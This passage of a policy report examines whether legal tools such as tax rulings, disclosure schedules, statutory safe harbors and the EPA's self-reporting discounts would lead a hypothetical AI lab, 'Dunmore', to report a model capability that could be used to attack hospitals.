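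The IRS also refuses many questions. It won't rule on hypothetical situations or compare alternative plans. It ordinarily won't rule on an issue it is already examining in the company's earlier returns, or on one it can't readily resolve without a new regulation. It keeps a list of subjects it usually avoids because the answers depend too heavily on the facts, such as whether an employee's pay is reasonable. It can refuse for lack of staff, too. Whether Dunmore's filters are good enough to protect hospitals depends at least as heavily on the facts as whether pay is reasonable, so an AI regulator that copied these rules might refuse to answer the question labs most want to ask.

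Normally, only the taxpayer who received a ruling can rely on it. When examiners later audit the company, they check that it described the facts accurately and carried out the deal as planned. The IRS can revoke a ruling it decides is wrong, but generally not retroactively if the company relied on it in good faith for a planned deal and the law hasn't changed. It does revoke retroactively if the company misstated or left out a controlling fact, or if the ruling covers a continuing activity and the controlling facts change. Selling access to a model is a continuing activity, and each update could change those facts. If one did, Dunmore would face the problem that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter.

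### What the examiners find out

The lawyers who write rulings work separately from the examiners who audit tax returns, but they share a lot of information. If the lawyers plan to rule against a company, they warn it and give it ten days to withdraw its request. The table shows what the examiners then learn.

| What happens | What the lawyers send the examiners |
|---|---|
| The IRS issues a ruling, favorable or not | A copy |
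| The IRS declines to rule | Usually a memo, sometimes with the lawyers' views |
| The company withdraws after the lawyers have formed an unfavorable view | Usually a memo, sometimes with the lawyers' views |
| The company withdraws and states in writing that it is abandoning the deal | Usually nothing |
| The company withdraws before the lawyers have formed an unfavorable view | Usually nothing |
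| The company holds preliminary talks but never applies | Possibly a memo, sometimes with the lawyers' views |

A company can't avoid this by asking anonymously, because the IRS requires its name even for preliminary talks. According to Givati's figures, taxpayers withdrew nearly one in five ruling requests between 2002 and 2006, or about 320 of an average of 1,652 a year.

The exception for abandoned deals makes sense in tax, since a deal that never happens creates no tax. It would work less well for AI, because if Dunmore withdrew its request and canceled the release, it would still have a model that could attack hospitals, and another lab might be months from building a similar one. A regulator would want to use that information even though Dunmore had done nothing wrong, and Dunmore would want to know beforehand how the regulator planned to use it.

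### Why companies seldom ask

The IRS issued 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981 and only 1,436 in 2007. That year taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, so they disagreed with the agency about many issues on which they had not sought a ruling. Recent totals are harder to find. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) reports that the agency's lawyers closed 4,741 "guidance and assistance" cases in fiscal year 2025. That category seems to include rulings, but it also covers treaties, legislation and letters from members of Congress. The lawyers received 19,189 new cases in the Tax Court alone that year.

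The comparison with disputes is loose, because many disputes are about missing records or past events on which nobody could have sought a ruling. Still, 1,436 is small for an economy the size of America's.

Givati thinks companies seldom request advance rulings mainly because asking puts them in a worse position than keeping quiet. He doesn't think the cost of applying explains it, because the IRS charged nothing until 1987 and at most $600 until 1990, yet it issued only 3,920 rulings in 1989.

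The first problem is that requesting a ruling draws the IRS's attention. In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual and corporate returns, but it reads every request for a ruling. In several industries it audited all of the very large companies, so they had little to lose from the extra attention. Still, even a full audit misses things, and a request points officials to the doubtful issue.

Companies may also prefer the local examiner's judgment to that of the experts in Washington because the examiner makes more mistakes, and mistakes help the company on balance. When an examiner wrongly accepts a company's position, the company saves money and won't complain. It can appeal if the examiner wrongly rejects the position.

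A favorable ruling also affects other taxpayers because the IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed. Other companies can't formally rely on them, but their lawyers and even judges cite them. Givati argues that this makes the IRS more reluctant to agree with a company in a ruling than in an audit, which stays private. Finally, a company that has already completed its deal can't back out, so it will probably fight a large tax bill in court. The IRS may concede if it fears that a judge would set a costly precedent.

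Requesting a ruling does have some benefits for a company. A ruling protects it from penalties, but Givati thinks that a company with a reasonable reading of an unclear law seldom faces a real risk of penalties. The company can also hint that it will drop the deal if the IRS rules against it, which may sway the IRS if the deal would bring in tax.

This account is plausible, but Givati inferred the motives from the incentives and the low numbers, without asking companies why they stayed away. Another possible reason is that the IRS has repeatedly changed what it will rule on. The Tax Adviser recounts that by the early 1990s the agency had stopped ruling on several common types of corporate reorganization, and that it has recently become more generous. In March 2026 the New York State Bar Association said that past changes of this kind had made taxpayers reluctant to apply, according to Bloomberg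 Law's *Bar Group Urges IRS to Resume ‘Significant Issue’ Letter Rulings* (2026). The IRS brought back rulings on significant issues within about two months, according to WICPA's *IRS establishes program for rulings on significant issues* (2026).

One of Givati's predictions offers a partial test. He expected little growth in applications for advance pricing agreements, in which a multinational company settles with the IRS how to price sales between its own subsidiaries. But demand has been rising. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026) reports a growing backlog of applications. The IRS completed 142 agreements in 2024 and 110 in 2025, as the office's staff fell from 126 to 108. The prediction failed, but the result may still fit the theory, because auditors already know to look at these prices and a large company therefore reveals little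 by applying.

### A worked example

Suppose a company will make $6 million from a deal if the IRS accepts its reading of the law. If the IRS rejects that reading, the company will owe another $10 million and lose money on the deal. These numbers are invented and ignore penalties and fees.

If the IRS would accept a company's reading of the tax law, asking for a ruling makes no difference. If the IRS would reject it, a company that asks drops the deal and makes nothing. A company that goes ahead without asking might have a 40% chance of being caught. It would then pay an average of $4 million in extra tax and keep an average of $2 million, so it is better off not asking.

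The company requests a ruling only if the profit it would give up is less than $4 million, the extra tax multiplied by the chance of detection. The chance that the IRS would rule against the company doesn't matter, because both costs arise only in that case. With a 1% chance of detection, the threshold drops to $100,000, and hardly anyone would pay $43,700 for a ruling on a deal that small. Companies therefore request rulings on deals that are barely worth doing, or on issues that auditors would probably find anyway.

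Dunmore can make the same calculation. In the earlier example, concealing a hazard carries a 20% chance of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $20 million, so Dunmore would ask about its filters only if an unfavorable answer would cost it less than that. Canceling a major release would cost far more, but if an unfavorable answer meant only adding $5 million of filters, Dunmore would ask. IRS lawyers already tell applicants whether minor changes to a deal would earn it a favorable ruling. An AI regulator that similarly helped labs fix their plans would probably hear about more plans than one that only approved or rejected them.

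### When can both sides gain?

Tax is close to a zero-sum game, because each dollar of tax that a ruling saves the company is a dollar the government doesn't collect. For both to gain, the ruling has to save them something else, such as the cost of a dispute. Suppose a later dispute would cost the company and the IRS $1 million each in lawyers and staff, while settling the question in advance would cost them $200,000 each. Settling early would save $1.6 million for them to divide, so there may be a deal that suits them both.

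*When Are Enhanced Relationship Tax Compliance Programs Mutually Beneficial?* (De Simone, Sansing and Seidman, 2013) models programs like the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process, in which large companies disclose their uncertain positions and try to settle them with the agency before filing a return. In their model, such a program often, but not always, benefits both sides because it lowers their combined costs. Companies in the program are less inclined to claim weak positions, and the tax authority is less inclined to challenge strong ones.

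*Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2017) models the rulings themselves. An investor decides whether to pay for a ruling, and a tax authority that wants revenue decides what to charge. Rulings can benefit both if, for example, they reduce audit costs or help the authority detect doubtful positions. Certainty may also persuade the investor to go ahead with a project that an unpredictable tax bill would have prevented, and the authority can then tax that project.

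An early report from Dunmore could create a much larger gain than any of these, because it could prevent attacks on hospitals. However, most of that gain would go to the hospitals and their patients, who would not be parties to the bargain between Dunmore and the regulator. The regulator might offer generous terms on the public's behalf, but Dunmore would still compare those terms with what it would lose by delaying the release.

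### The schedule that changed the accounts

The IRS has also tried requiring firms to disclose uncertain positions. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required companies to record a reserve for tax benefits they might have to pay back. A company that claims a $10 million benefit and thinks it may lose $4 million of it records a $4 million reserve. The published figure is a total covering many positions, years and countries, so the IRS could see that a company had doubts but not what they were about.

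The IRS introduced Schedule UTP, short for "uncertain tax position", for tax years beginning in 2010. Large companies had to list and briefly describe each federal income tax position for which they had recorded a reserve in audited accounts. They also had to list positions for which they had recorded no reserve because they expected to go to court. The rule first covered companies with at least $100 million in assets, and by 2014 the threshold had fallen to $10 million.

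At the same time, the IRS dropped a draft requirement to estimate the most tax that each position could cost. It also promised not to claim that legal advice had lost its confidentiality just because a company had shown it to its auditors. Schedule UTP therefore combined a duty to disclose with a modest assurance about how the IRS would use the company's own analysis.

Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, compared companies' public accounts with their confidential tax returns before and after the change. Their reserves fell, but they didn't claim fewer tax benefits on their returns. Some companies had apparently kept claiming the benefits but stopped recording reserves for them, so they had nothing to list on the schedule.

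*The financial reporting and tax aggressiveness implications of schedule utp* also reports that the reserves became smaller and changed less from year to year. Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP* notes that about half of the companies that filed the schedule listed only one position, although companies' reserves typically came to 1% or 2% of their assets, or $100 million to $200 million for a company with $10 billion in assets. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, since the reserves also cover state and foreign taxes, which the schedule leaves out.

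*Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?* (Wu, 2022) offers a kinder interpretation. It finds that companies had been setting aside too much, and that after the schedule their reserves were about adequate and more accurate. On this view, companies removed the excess and hid nothing. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that wants to avoid the schedule would presumably cut its least justified reserves first, and in both accounts the duty to report recorded reserves changed what companies recorded.

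### What a lab might not write down

If a law required labs to report any capability they had classified as dangerous, Dunmore's testers could describe their result as "preliminary" or "inconclusive", and Dunmore would have nothing to report. The testers might even believe that description, given how widely the experts who tested Anthropic's model disagreed.

This would do more damage in a lab than in a tax department. A reserve is mostly a number in the accounts, and cutting it doesn't change the deal behind it. Engineers use written findings to decide what their filters should block, and the next team of testers uses them to decide where to look. If Dunmore's lawyers persuade the staff to discuss results only by phone, the lab may lose track of what its model can do. Companies also changed their reserves even though outside auditors had to approve the accounts, and labs' risk classifications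 seldom get such a regular check.

A duty based on what testers observed, such as the share of simulated attacks that succeeded, would leave less room for relabeling, though a lab could still skip the test.

Towery had firms' tax returns as well as their accounts, so she could tell whether they had changed their behavior or only their bookkeeping. Officials would likewise need labs' test logs to tell whether reported findings fell because models were safer or because labs worded their reports more carefully.

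### When a private ruling becomes a favor

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked tax rulings that the accounting firm PwC had obtained from Luxembourg for more than 340 companies, including Pepsi and IKEA. Many approved arrangements for moving profits through Luxembourg at very low tax rates, in some cases below 1%. A single official had approved a large share of the rulings.

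The companies had disclosed their plans in detail before carrying them out, which is what an advance ruling is meant to achieve. But Luxembourg had little reason to object, because it collected a small amount of tax on profits that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The countries where the companies did business lost much more and didn't know about the rulings. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees over the leak. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction of one of them, Raphaël Halet, had violated his freedom of expression.

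The European Union responded with a directive in 2015. Since 2017, it has required member states to automatically send one another basic information about their cross-border rulings, usually within a few months. This information is not public. In 2021, EU auditors found that member states made little use of the tax information they exchanged, so the directive may have done less than its drafters hoped.

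Apple's case shows that a ruling can give a firm little protection if it turns out to be a favor. In 1991 and 2007, Irish officials approved a method by which two Apple subsidiaries assigned most of their profits to head offices that, according to the European Commission, existed only on paper. The Commission calculated that one subsidiary paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% on its European profits in 2014, or €50 for every €1 million. In 2016 the Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid and ordered it to recover up to €13 billion. Ireland and Apple both appealed. A lower EU court sided with them in 2020, but the Court of Justice issued a final judgment in the Commission's favor in September 2024.

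Apple had to pay a decade of back taxes on arrangements that a government had approved. But the EU's courts rejected the European Commission's claims over Luxembourg's rulings for Fiat and Amazon, so a company can't easily tell in advance whether its ruling will hold up.

A government that promised leniency to a lab would face a temptation like Luxembourg's. It would get the lab's jobs and taxes, while an attack using the lab's model could shut down hospitals in any country. Other countries couldn't object to a secret promise. The IMF's *Tax Law Technical Note* (2016) warns of the risks of confidential rulings, and the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks whether publishing them would be enough or governments should abolish them.

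Publicity may deter some companies from seeking rulings. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors have been avoiding rulings as disclosure rules have multiplied. In the United States, however, the IRS has published its rulings with the names removed since 1977, after losing two freedom-of-information cases, and it still issued 5,782 in 1981. But removing the name protects a company only if many others could have made the same request. There are so few frontier labs that Dunmore's competitors could probably guess whose model an anonymous ruling described.

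## Do statutory safe harbors make firms share more information?

A statutory safe harbor automatically covers every firm that meets its conditions, whereas a firm has to request a no-action letter or a tax ruling. Congress has passed several safe harbors for companies that said they were withholding useful information for fear of being sued. Three of them cover company forecasts (1995), the Year 2000 computer problem (1998) and cyber threats (2015). Each protects the act of sharing information but does not excuse any violation that the information reveals.

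### Forecasts that turn out wrong

Before 1995, a company that predicted strong profits and then missed them risked a lawsuit from its shareholders. The easiest way to avoid such a suit was to make no predictions. A House committee complained that lawyers were filing these suits within hours or days of a large drop in the share price, according to the SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997). In December 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto, partly to get companies to share more of their forecasts with investors.

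Suppose a chip maker forecasts $2 billion in sales, then loses its biggest customer and sells only $1.5 billion. One of its two main defenses under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* is that it identified the forecast as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. A warning that the biggest customer was reviewing its contract would probably be enough, but a remark that business is uncertain would not.

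The other defense depends on what the company's executives knew. Even if the company gave no warning, shareholders must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge, not just reckless disregard, that it was false or misleading.

American Express tried both defenses in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). In May 2001 the company had predicted that its losses on risky bonds would be much lower for the rest of the year than in the first quarter, but in July it took a further charge of $826 million. A federal appeals court found the company's warnings too vague, partly because the wording had stayed the same while the problem grew. The company still won because the shareholders had not shown that anyone knew the prediction was false.

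The word "or" separates the two defenses, so a company with good warnings may be protected even if it knew its forecast was false. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* defends that reading, while the SEC has urged courts to consider what the company already knew when judging its warnings. Such questions took years to litigate. *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Rosen 2007) counts 21 appeals court decisions and nearly 230 district court decisions on the safe harbor by late 2006. Labs relying on a new AI statute would probably face a similar wait to learn what its words meant.

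The safe harbor also has large gaps. It applies only to private lawsuits under federal securities law, so the SEC can still bring a case. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, takeover bids or formal financial statements, and it generally excludes companies with certain securities convictions or antifraud orders in the previous three years. An AI law could easily copy that last exclusion. Dunmore's lawyers would also like the rule that a court must halt most of the plaintiffs' demands for internal documents while it decides whether the safe harbor ends the case.

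But this law protects statements about the future. Dunmore's finding is mostly about what its model can already do, so a close copy of the law would not cover it.

### Did companies forecast more?

At first, the federal safe harbor didn't seem to make firms share more. After a year, the SEC's staff reported that companies were reluctant to provide much more forward-looking information than before. Companies said they were waiting to see how courts would read the law, and that they still feared lawsuits in state courts, where the safe harbor might not protect them. In a letter, 181 electronics industry executives made the same complaint about state courts.

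This evidence was thin. The staff had relied on conversations and their routine review of filings, and one commissioner, Steven Wallman, noted that the staff had contacted corporate officers only after largely finishing the report. The 181 executives were also lobbying for a change in the law. Congress made that change in 1998, moving most securities class actions to federal court.

By contrast, a more systematic count in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that significantly more of the 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies it covered issued forecasts of earnings or sales after the law than before it. The average number of forecasts also rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if the law caused it.

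The increase was probably small in absolute terms. An earlier version of the study found 1,178 forecasts by 547 companies in 1994 and 1996 combined (Stanford Business School, 1998), or about one per company per year. If the number had doubled between those years, the average company would have issued less than one extra forecast a year.

Changes other than the safe harbor may also explain part of the increase. The same law restricted shareholder suits in other ways, for example by requiring plaintiffs to give detailed evidence of fraud at the start. The economy also differed between the two years. Comparing companies at high and low risk of a lawsuit helps account for the change in the economy, but young technology companies attract lawsuits and may also have had more news to announce in 1996.

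Firms issued more forecasts under the law, and Johnson and colleagues found no significant change in forecast errors. Critics had feared that the law would let firms exaggerate.

The timing of the forecasts is less encouraging for anyone who, like Dunmore's hospitals, needs to hear about dangers early. According to Stanford Business School, most of the increase came from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. Even with legal protection, companies still tended to announce trouble only shortly before it would have come out anyway.

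The threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to disclose information as well as to withhold it. In 2010 a Supreme Court ruling reduced foreign companies' exposure to American shareholder suits, and Naughton and colleagues (2019) found that these companies then issued fewer forecasts. De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin (2020), in *Protecting Forward Looking Statements*, connect this result to an older theory that companies disclose bad news early because a sudden collapse in the share price invites a lawsuit.

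The two results are compatible. The 1995 safe harbor mainly made it less risky to issue a forecast, while the 2010 ruling made both disclosure and concealment less risky for the companies it covered. If this difference explains the results, a law that shielded Dunmore from lawsuits in general might lead it to report less, while one that protected only the report would leave it with a reason to report.

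### Did the warnings become boilerplate?

The first defense rewards companies for writing warnings, and they wrote many. In January 1997 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that companies were using "even more boilerplate" instead of forecasting more clearly. De la Parra and colleagues searched 132,303 annual reports for lists of words, such as "expect" and "believe", that mark a sentence as forward-looking. They found that the share of reports with such a list rose from 13% to 91% over about two decades. Companies seem to have copied others in their industry, mostly in the first seven years.

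A standard list of words doesn't prove that the warnings are empty. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) reports that companies more likely to be sued wrote more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and made it easier to read. They didn't remove the extra warnings when that risk fell. Warnings pile up this way because a company risks little by keeping an unnecessary one but could lose a case by leaving one out.

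A lab would have the same incentive. If a statute protected any lab that published "meaningful" warnings about its models, Dunmore could warn with every release that skilled or unskilled users might misuse the model against critical infrastructure. The warning would be true, but a hospital reading it would not learn that this model was different from the last one. A drafter could partly avoid this by protecting only warnings that include specific details, such as which test Dunmore ran and how often the attack succeeded.

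### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computers stored the year as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In 1998, a hospital needed to know whether its suppliers' equipment would still work on January 1, 2000. But a supplier could be sued if it promised that its equipment was ready and was wrong, and if it admitted a fault, its customers could use the admission as evidence against it.

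The U.S. Congress's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) dealt with both fears. If a company labeled a written statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", a private plaintiff generally could not use it to prove that its contents were true. If a statement about the Year 2000 problem turned out to be false, the company was liable only if the plaintiff had "clear and convincing evidence" that it knew the statement was false, intended to deceive or was reckless. For a statement repeated from someone else, the plaintiff could instead show, by the same standard, that the company failed to disclose that it had not checked the statement or was not its source. The Act protected companies less than the forecast law, under which a reckless company can escape liability.

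Federal agencies could offer more protection by designating a request for information as special under the Act. The agency then had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use them, directly or indirectly, in a civil lawsuit. Agencies and plaintiffs could still obtain the same information separately through their own legal powers. This is close to the use protection described earlier, and under a similar law, agencies and plaintiffs could still obtain Dunmore's original test logs.

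The exceptions were broad. Regulators could still use labeled disclosures in enforcement cases, and courts could refuse protection to a company acting in bad faith. Advertisements to consumers didn't qualify. Most importantly, the Act applied only to claims based exclusively on a company's statements, so the hospital could still sue if the equipment failed.

The Act was also temporary, covering statements made between July 1998 and July 2001. A separate exemption, which ended on the same date, let competitors cooperate on the problem without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't fix prices, divide markets or organize boycotts. Congress could be fairly generous because the hazard was easy to define and would soon be over. "Dangerous capabilities" are harder to define, and no one knows when labs will stop finding them.

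### What is known of its effect

Nobody seems to have measured how much information the Act produced, and the surviving evidence is mixed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* four months after the Act passed. The report describes industry's earlier complaints that fear of lawsuits was holding back disclosure, but it also says that companies were still reluctant to admit poor progress, even though an SEC rule required listed companies to disclose it. Companies most often blamed lawsuits and the loss of competitive advantage, and the Act could do little about the second.

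GAO, Congress's audit agency, listed railroads, health care and local police among the areas where the government lacked information. It suggested that officials consider requiring disclosure if industry associations couldn't collect enough information voluntarily. Later government reports included data on railroads and health care providers.

In remarks published by International Information Programs, an official defending the surveys stressed that the Act guaranteed companies confidentiality. The official added that government agencies had audited some of the answers from electric power companies and found no major discrepancies. This is a reasonable sign that companies weren't simply making up favorable answers, although the official was defending the government's own work.

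By 1999, however, companies had other reasons to share. Their customers were asking, the deadline was fixed and approaching, and a supplier that refused to answer presumably looked unready. It is therefore impossible to say how much the legal protection contributed.

The committee soon decided that protecting statements solved only part of the problem, because one company's failure could cause its customers to fail and set off a chain of lawsuits. In July 1999 Congress passed a second law, which limited liability for the failures themselves. Some people also kept quiet for reasons that no American statute would have changed. Deseret News reported that Senator Bob Bennett, when he closed the committee, said many people overseas had been "simply embarrassed" about their problems.

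### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest of the three to what Dunmore would need. It lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to defend against one, with the government or with one another. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) summarizes the law's core as protection from liability for specified monitoring and sharing. A company that follows the rules can have a lawsuit over the sharing dismissed. Before sharing, it must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, and reports to the government generally must go through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

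The law also lets companies share information without losing their trade secrets or legal privileges. The public can't obtain the material through a records request, competitors don't break antitrust law by exchanging it, and regulators can't use it to take action against a company's lawful activities. But a company can still be sued over a breach caused by its own poor security.

Part of Dunmore's finding might qualify. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) explains that the law's definition of a "cyber threat indicator" includes security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. If Dunmore's model had broken in through a particular flaw in hospital software, Dunmore could probably report that flaw under the law. Dunmore's broader finding, that people of moderate skill can now carry out such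 attacks, fits the definition less well.

### How much did companies share?

In 2016, DHS set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which participants can send and receive technical data, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. The table comes from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

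| Year | Participants | Of which non-federal | Items shared, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half and the number of items by 93%. The legal protection didn't change during that time, so it can't explain the fall. According to The Record, most of the lost items had come from a single federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million and stopped because of unspecified security concerns. The legal protection is for private companies, so it presumably wasn't why the agency had been sharing.

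The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading, because one cybersecurity company joined that March and added more than four million items to each of two collections. Without that company's items, the total would have been below 2.3 million. The totals also seem to count some items twice, because the collection for federal agencies includes material from the collection for companies.

The number of contributors is more informative. Only 2 of the 188 participants sent CISA any indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the rest took part only as recipients.

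The inspector general's reports suggest several practical reasons. The program had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and by the second year its manager could give it only a fifth of her time. Some participants had technical trouble or wanted training. Eleven of the 17 that gave feedback on the data's quality said it lacked the context they needed to act on it. Participants received the same data whether or not they contributed, so contributing brought them little direct benefit.

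These figures cover only sharing through DHS' system. The law also protects companies that share directly with one another or through industry groups, and MeriTalk reports that inspectors general from several agencies found that sharing had improved overall in 2021 and 2022. Nobody has a good count of private sharing before and after 2015, so the law may have increased sharing more than the DHS figures suggest. But it has a poor record of getting companies to share information with the government.

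### A shield that keeps expiring

The 2015 law had a ten-year limit and expired on September 30, 2025, just before a long government shutdown. Congress has since kept it going through short extensions and let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension, approved on September 2, 2026, runs to December 11. As of early December, Congress had not passed another.

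Banks, utilities and other industries want the cyber threat-sharing law's liability protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026), and the White House has also asked for a long renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A safe harbor can therefore expire because of a dispute that has little to do with whether it works.

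A drop in sharing during the lapses could show how much the law matters, but the inspector general's figures stop at 2024, before the first lapse. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes how President Trump's AI task force discussed in November ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The existing safe harbor was then a month from expiring.

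An attacker's internet address may be useless within weeks, but a lawsuit over Dunmore's model could come years after the report, when the law protecting the report may have expired. A statute could prevent this problem by permanently protecting any report a lab makes while the law is in force.

### Is legal protection enough?

Legal protection is not enough to make firms share information. In 2018, when the cybersecurity law had been in force for more than two years, 243 of the 252 participants in DHS' system contributed nothing. Firms also sometimes share information without statutory protection. Technology companies were already issuing some forecasts in 1994, and Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do.

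A safe harbor can still matter at the margin. The best evidence is that forecasting rose most among the companies most likely to be sued. But forecasts are a favorable case. A company that makes no forecast can't be sued for making a wrong one, so much of the legal risk comes from the statement itself, and protecting the statement removes much of that risk. Dunmore's main risk comes from releasing a model that it knows to be dangerous. Its position is more like that of the equipment suppliers in 1998, who could speak more safely under the first Year 2000 law but remained liable if their machines failed.

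A shield for reports would therefore most help labs that want to tell the government but whose lawyers are stopping them, and there may well be some. A lab that would rather keep its finding secret also needs a reason to report, such as a duty, a customer who insists on an answer, or a lower penalty for coming forward.

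## What happens when regulators reward firms for reporting themselves?

Since the 1970s, American regulators have offered lower penalties to people and firms that report themselves. The environmental record is the closest to Dunmore's case, because a factory that suspects a leak has much the same choices as a lab. It can report the leak, fix it quietly or avoid looking for it.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

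A fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually has two parts. The "economic benefit" part takes back what the firm gained by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it never bought. The "gravity" part is punishment on top. Under the Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, EPA (2021) waives all of the gravity part for a firm that meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program.
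- The law didn't already require the monitoring that revealed the violation.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of the discovery.
- It came forward before a regulator or anyone else was likely to expose the violation.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed a similar violation in the past few years.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or settlement.
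- It cooperated with the agency.

A firm that fails only the first condition still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. The agency also offers a loose assurance that it won't recommend criminal prosecution. According to EPA guidance, the 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has good reason to suspect a violation, so a firm can't delay the deadline by keeping its executives uninformed. EPA (2000) lengthened the limit from the original ten days.

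The policy is only guidance for the agency's staff, and a firm can't enforce it in court. It also excludes the most dangerous violations, which the public would most want to hear about early. Even so, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

### What firms confessed to

Most of the early disclosures were about paperwork. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases between 1994 and 1999 with more than 20,000 that the EPA had pursued in its ordinary cases over the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17% of the others.

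The fines support the same conclusion. Before any discount, the average fine for a self-reported violation was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. Many records lacked a fine, and Pfaff and Sanchirico had to classify the self-reported violations themselves, but neither problem easily explains such a large gap.

A 1998 EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations disclosed at 314 facilities. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them because it had not notified authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Firefighters need that information, but a reader who saw only the total might have thought the violations were leaks.

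The design of the discount may explain much of this pattern. Suppose the EPA would fine a firm $1 million for a violation and has a 20% chance of finding it without the firm's help. A firm that stays quiet then pays $200,000 on average. If gravity makes up 90% of the fine, the firm pays $100,000 after reporting, so it reports. If gravity makes up only half, because the firm saved a lot of money by not controlling its pollution, it would pay $500,000 after reporting, so it stays quiet. In general, a firm reports only if gravity's share of the fine exceeds the chance of escaping detection. GTE paid $52,264 and avoided $2.38 million, or 98% of the total.

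Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations too. Emissions may be harder to find than missing forms. Admitting to illegal emissions may help a firm's neighbors sue it, while a corrected paperwork error usually gives them no grounds to sue. Some firms may have confessed to small violations to distract the agency from large ones. The second of the nine conditions probably contributes as well, since many large polluters must monitor their emissions by law and get no credit for reporting violations found that way.

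The data don't separate these explanations and also leave out firms that audited themselves, fixed what they found and told nobody. But several of the explanations would apply to a lab. If a regulator waived fines but did not reduce the cost of a delayed release, Dunmore might report a late risk summary and still withhold its hospital finding.

### Does the threat of inspection prompt reports?

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities use the Audit Policy. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had targeted them for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

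The EPA has used this threat openly. It wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations before federal and state officials stepped up inspections. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes the letter. Mills that received it could get a penalty discount for reporting and had reason to expect that staying silent would soon become riskier.

*Corporate Self Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that didn't use the policy but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. Because inspections are a common way of catching violators, the comparison group would tend to have been inspected often, which could hide the effect of inspections on disclosure.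 *Coerced Confessions* is therefore probably the better guide, and its result fits the theory that firms weigh a discount against their chance of getting caught.

This is discouraging for a regulator that hopes to offer labs leniency instead of inspecting them. Factory managers who read about the Audit Policy have usually met an inspector. Officials have much less experience examining a lab's test files, so the same penalty reduction would give Dunmore less reason to report.

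### Did the firms that reported do better afterward?

A firm that discloses a violation may have started policing itself properly, or may only want to appear so. To find out which, Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that hadn't. The matched facilities had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in each of the two previous years. Toffel and Short followed 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed, for up to five years afterward.

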